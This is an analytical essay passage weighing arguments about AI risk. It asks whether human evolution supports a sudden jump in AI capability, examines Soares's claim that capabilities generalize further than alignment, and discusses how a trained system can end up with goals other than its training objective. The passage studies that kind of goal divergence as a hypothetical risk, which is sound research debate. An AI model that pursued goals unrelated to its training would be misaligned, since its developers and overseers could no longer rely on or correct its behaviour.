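Human evolution offers only a little support for the claim that AI capabilities will jump suddenly. Humans leapt ahead at least partly because culture preserved learning that had previously died with each generation, and AI training already preserves what models learn. The analogy still offers some support because nobody fully understands how culture took off, and because models still lose what they learn while in use. Better evidence will come from AI itself. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research keeps rising but progress does not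 speed up, that will be evidence against a jump. Sustained acceleration would be evidence for one, as would a system that learns autonomously in subjects without an easy test of success.

The claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment does not depend on the bottleneck. Soares argues that systems learn competence from the world but not good goals, and his argument would be equally strong if genomes were a million times larger. Human history adds little support for the claim, since people kept reproducing through most of their rise in ability. To test it, researchers need to measure whether the same alignment training still works as models become much more capable, including in situations where nobody can check the answers.

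The weaker claim, that a trained system can end up with goals other than its training objective, still holds, and the mouse is an example that involves no genome. The stronger prediction, that an AI's goals will bear almost no relation to its training, loses its main example, because humans never had fitness as a goal that they could keep or abandon. Evolution had no means of giving them that goal. Developers can reward the behaviour they want, so their chance of success depends on how well their examples separate the intended goal from others that would earn the same reward.
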